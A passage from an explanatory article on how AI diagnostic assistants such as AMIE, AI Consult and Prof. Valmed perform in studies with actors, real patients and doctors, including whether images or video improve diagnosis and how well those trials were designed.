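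The study could also easily have missed a modest difference, since even the 14-point gap between AMIE and the physicians in first diagnoses was barely statistically significant (p = 0.039). Video added speech and sight together, so the results don't show which of them helped. A pilot study included an audio-only version, but it had only 20 scenarios.

In automated tests of what it could perceive, the system scored only 3% on nystagmus, a rapid involuntary movement of the eyes, and 24% on tremors. In simulations of whole consultations, the developers replaced the video with captions, such as one stating that the patient pressed the lower right side of the abdomen and winced. The system didn't have to notice the wince, so these simulations have the same limitation as a text-only benchmark.

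### AMIE with real patients

Google has tested AMIE with real patients by text. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 adults at a Boston clinic who chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched each chat and could interrupt it for safety reasons, but never needed to.

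Eight weeks after the appointments, three doctors used the patients' records to establish the final diagnoses. AMIE's first diagnosis was right for 55 (56%) of the 98 patients who had their appointment, and its list of up to seven diagnoses included the right one for 88 (90%). Graders who didn't know the source of each answer found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinic's staff in the quality of their diagnoses or the safety of their plans. They rated the staff's plans as more practical and cost-effective.

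That is a good result for an assistant that could not examine anyone, but the comparison wasn't independent because the staff received AMIE's chat and suggested diagnoses before the appointment. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on a clinician's judgment, which AMIE's suggestions may have influenced.

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues grouped the results by whether a test had confirmed the diagnosis, not by whether the patient had a visible sign, so we can't tell how many of AMIE's errors a photograph would have prevented. The study also excluded mental health complaints, for which a patient's voice and expression are especially informative.

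#### Why comparing separate studies doesn't settle the question

AMIE's first diagnosis was right 56% of the time by text with real patients in the Boston clinic and 91% of the time by video with actors. In the study with actors, AMIE was about as accurate by text as by video, so most of the 35-point gap must come from something other than video. Actors follow a script with one correct answer, while real patients may have vague complaints that resolve before anyone identifies the cause. The two versions of AMIE also used different generations of Google's Gemini models.

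A larger study with real patients is under way. Schaekermann and Chen (2026), in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, announced a US trial with the healthcare provider Included Health. It will compare Google's AI with standard practice, so its results wouldn't show whether images or sound made a difference. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign patients to two versions of the same assistant, one limited to text.

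Such a trial could easily miss a real benefit if it enrolled everyone. Suppose a photograph matters for one patient in five and raises accuracy in that group from 60% to 85%, while accuracy stays at 85% for everyone else. Overall accuracy then rises only from 80% to 85%. A trial would need about 900 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this rise at the usual significance level. A trial limited to the patients for whom the photograph matters would need only about 50 in each group.

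### Text-based assistants for doctors

An assistant can also advise the doctor, who has seen the patient and can supply information the software lacks. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) evaluated such a tool, AI Consult, at Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi. AI Consult checks what clinicians enter in the electronic record during a visit and warns them about possible mistakes. Penda previously used fixed decision trees, which gave reminders for some common conditions but couldn't cover the variety of patients its clinicians see.

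The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the visits and found that clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. This is some of the best evidence that a text-based assistant can improve routine care.

However, both the tool and the reviewers depended on the written record. If a clinician overlooked a rash and did not record it, AI Consult had no basis for a warning and the reviewers had no basis for counting an error. The reductions therefore apply to mistakes detectable from the notes. In the interview with Narang, Adam Rodman, who worked on both AMIE in Boston and AI co-clinician, calls catching errors before they happen the most obvious use of diagnostic models. A tool that reads only the record would do this best when the doctor has observed the right things but drawn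 the wrong conclusion.

Another text-based assistant saved doctors time without making them more accurate. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes ALLIANCE, a randomized trial of Prof. Valmed, a language model certified in the EU as a medical product. Eighty-two physicians in Germany and Norway worked on three written cases of rare rheumatic diseases.

| | With Prof. Valmed | With usual resources |
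|---|---|---|
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |
| First diagnosis correct | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Correct diagnosis among the first three | 49.2% | 39.2% |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) adds that the two groups had scored 22.2% and 23.3% before consulting anything, so Prof. Valmed helped, but only about as much as the doctors' usual resources. The software alone also got 33.3% right. Doctors who used it reported an average confidence of 57%, far above their accuracy, and the researchers saw signs of overreliance.

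Both groups had the same text, so the lack of images can't explain why Prof. Valmed gave no advantage, though it may have made the cases harder for everyone. In one case, the patient had joint pain, hearing loss and redness in both eyes, and the diagnosis was Cogan syndrome, a disease that inflames the eyes and inner ears. Redness has many causes, and an eye examination could have narrowed them down.

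Another written case in ALLIANCE was dermatomyositis, which weakens the muscles and causes a characteristic rash. When the same disease was acted out over video, AI co-clinician recognized typical lesions on the knuckles and had the patient test muscle strength by raising the arms and standing up from a chair. Nobody has shown that a video examination would have helped the doctors in ALLIANCE, and a trial with written cases can't test this.

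### Trials of AI that reads the ECG or scan itself

Software that analyzes raw recordings can change care without a language model. In a randomized trial that Chin-Sheng Lin and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024, a neural network analyzed the ECGs of 15,965 hospital patients in Taiwan and alerted doctors to those at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients died in the group whose doctors received alerts, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That is about one fewer death per 140 patients, though the margin of error runs from a 1% to a 30% reduction in the risk of death.

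The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI in breast screening. Its first results, published in 2023, covered about 80,000 women. Radiologists who used AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under the standard practice of having two radiologists read each mammogram. AI also reduced the reading workload by 44%. Finding more cancers doesn't by itself prove that women live longer, since some of those cancers might never have caused harm.

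In both trials, doctors in the comparison group also had the ECG or mammogram, so the trials measure the benefit of adding software that can read it. They don't show how much better an AI assistant would do with the ECG or mammogram itself than with a written report of it.

### Regulation, developers' claims and everyday use

US law gives developers a reason to prefer text. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted from medical device regulation some software that advises doctors, but not software meant to analyze medical images or signals such as ECGs. An assistant that reads the radiologist's report may therefore reach hospitals more easily than one that reads the scan. In Europe, Prof. Valmed's certification allows its developer to sell it for medical use, but ALLIANCE shows that a certified product may not make doctors more accurate.

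Google makes limited claims for AMIE. Saab and colleagues stated in 2025 that it was not intended for clinical use at that stage. In *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*, Palepu and Schaekermann (2026) write that they need to study real patients before drawing any conclusions about the video version's practical value. They also acknowledge that their acted scenarios leave out important conditions in which seeing or hearing the patient would affect the diagnosis.

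Anyone can send a photograph of a rash to a general chatbot. In the Boston study, 24% of patients had already used a chatbot for their own health, but that figure doesn't show how many had sent a photograph. To estimate the harm from wrong answers, researchers would need to know how many people send medical images, how often the answers are wrong and what people do next. Benchmarks measure only the error rate, usually with clearer pictures than people take at home.
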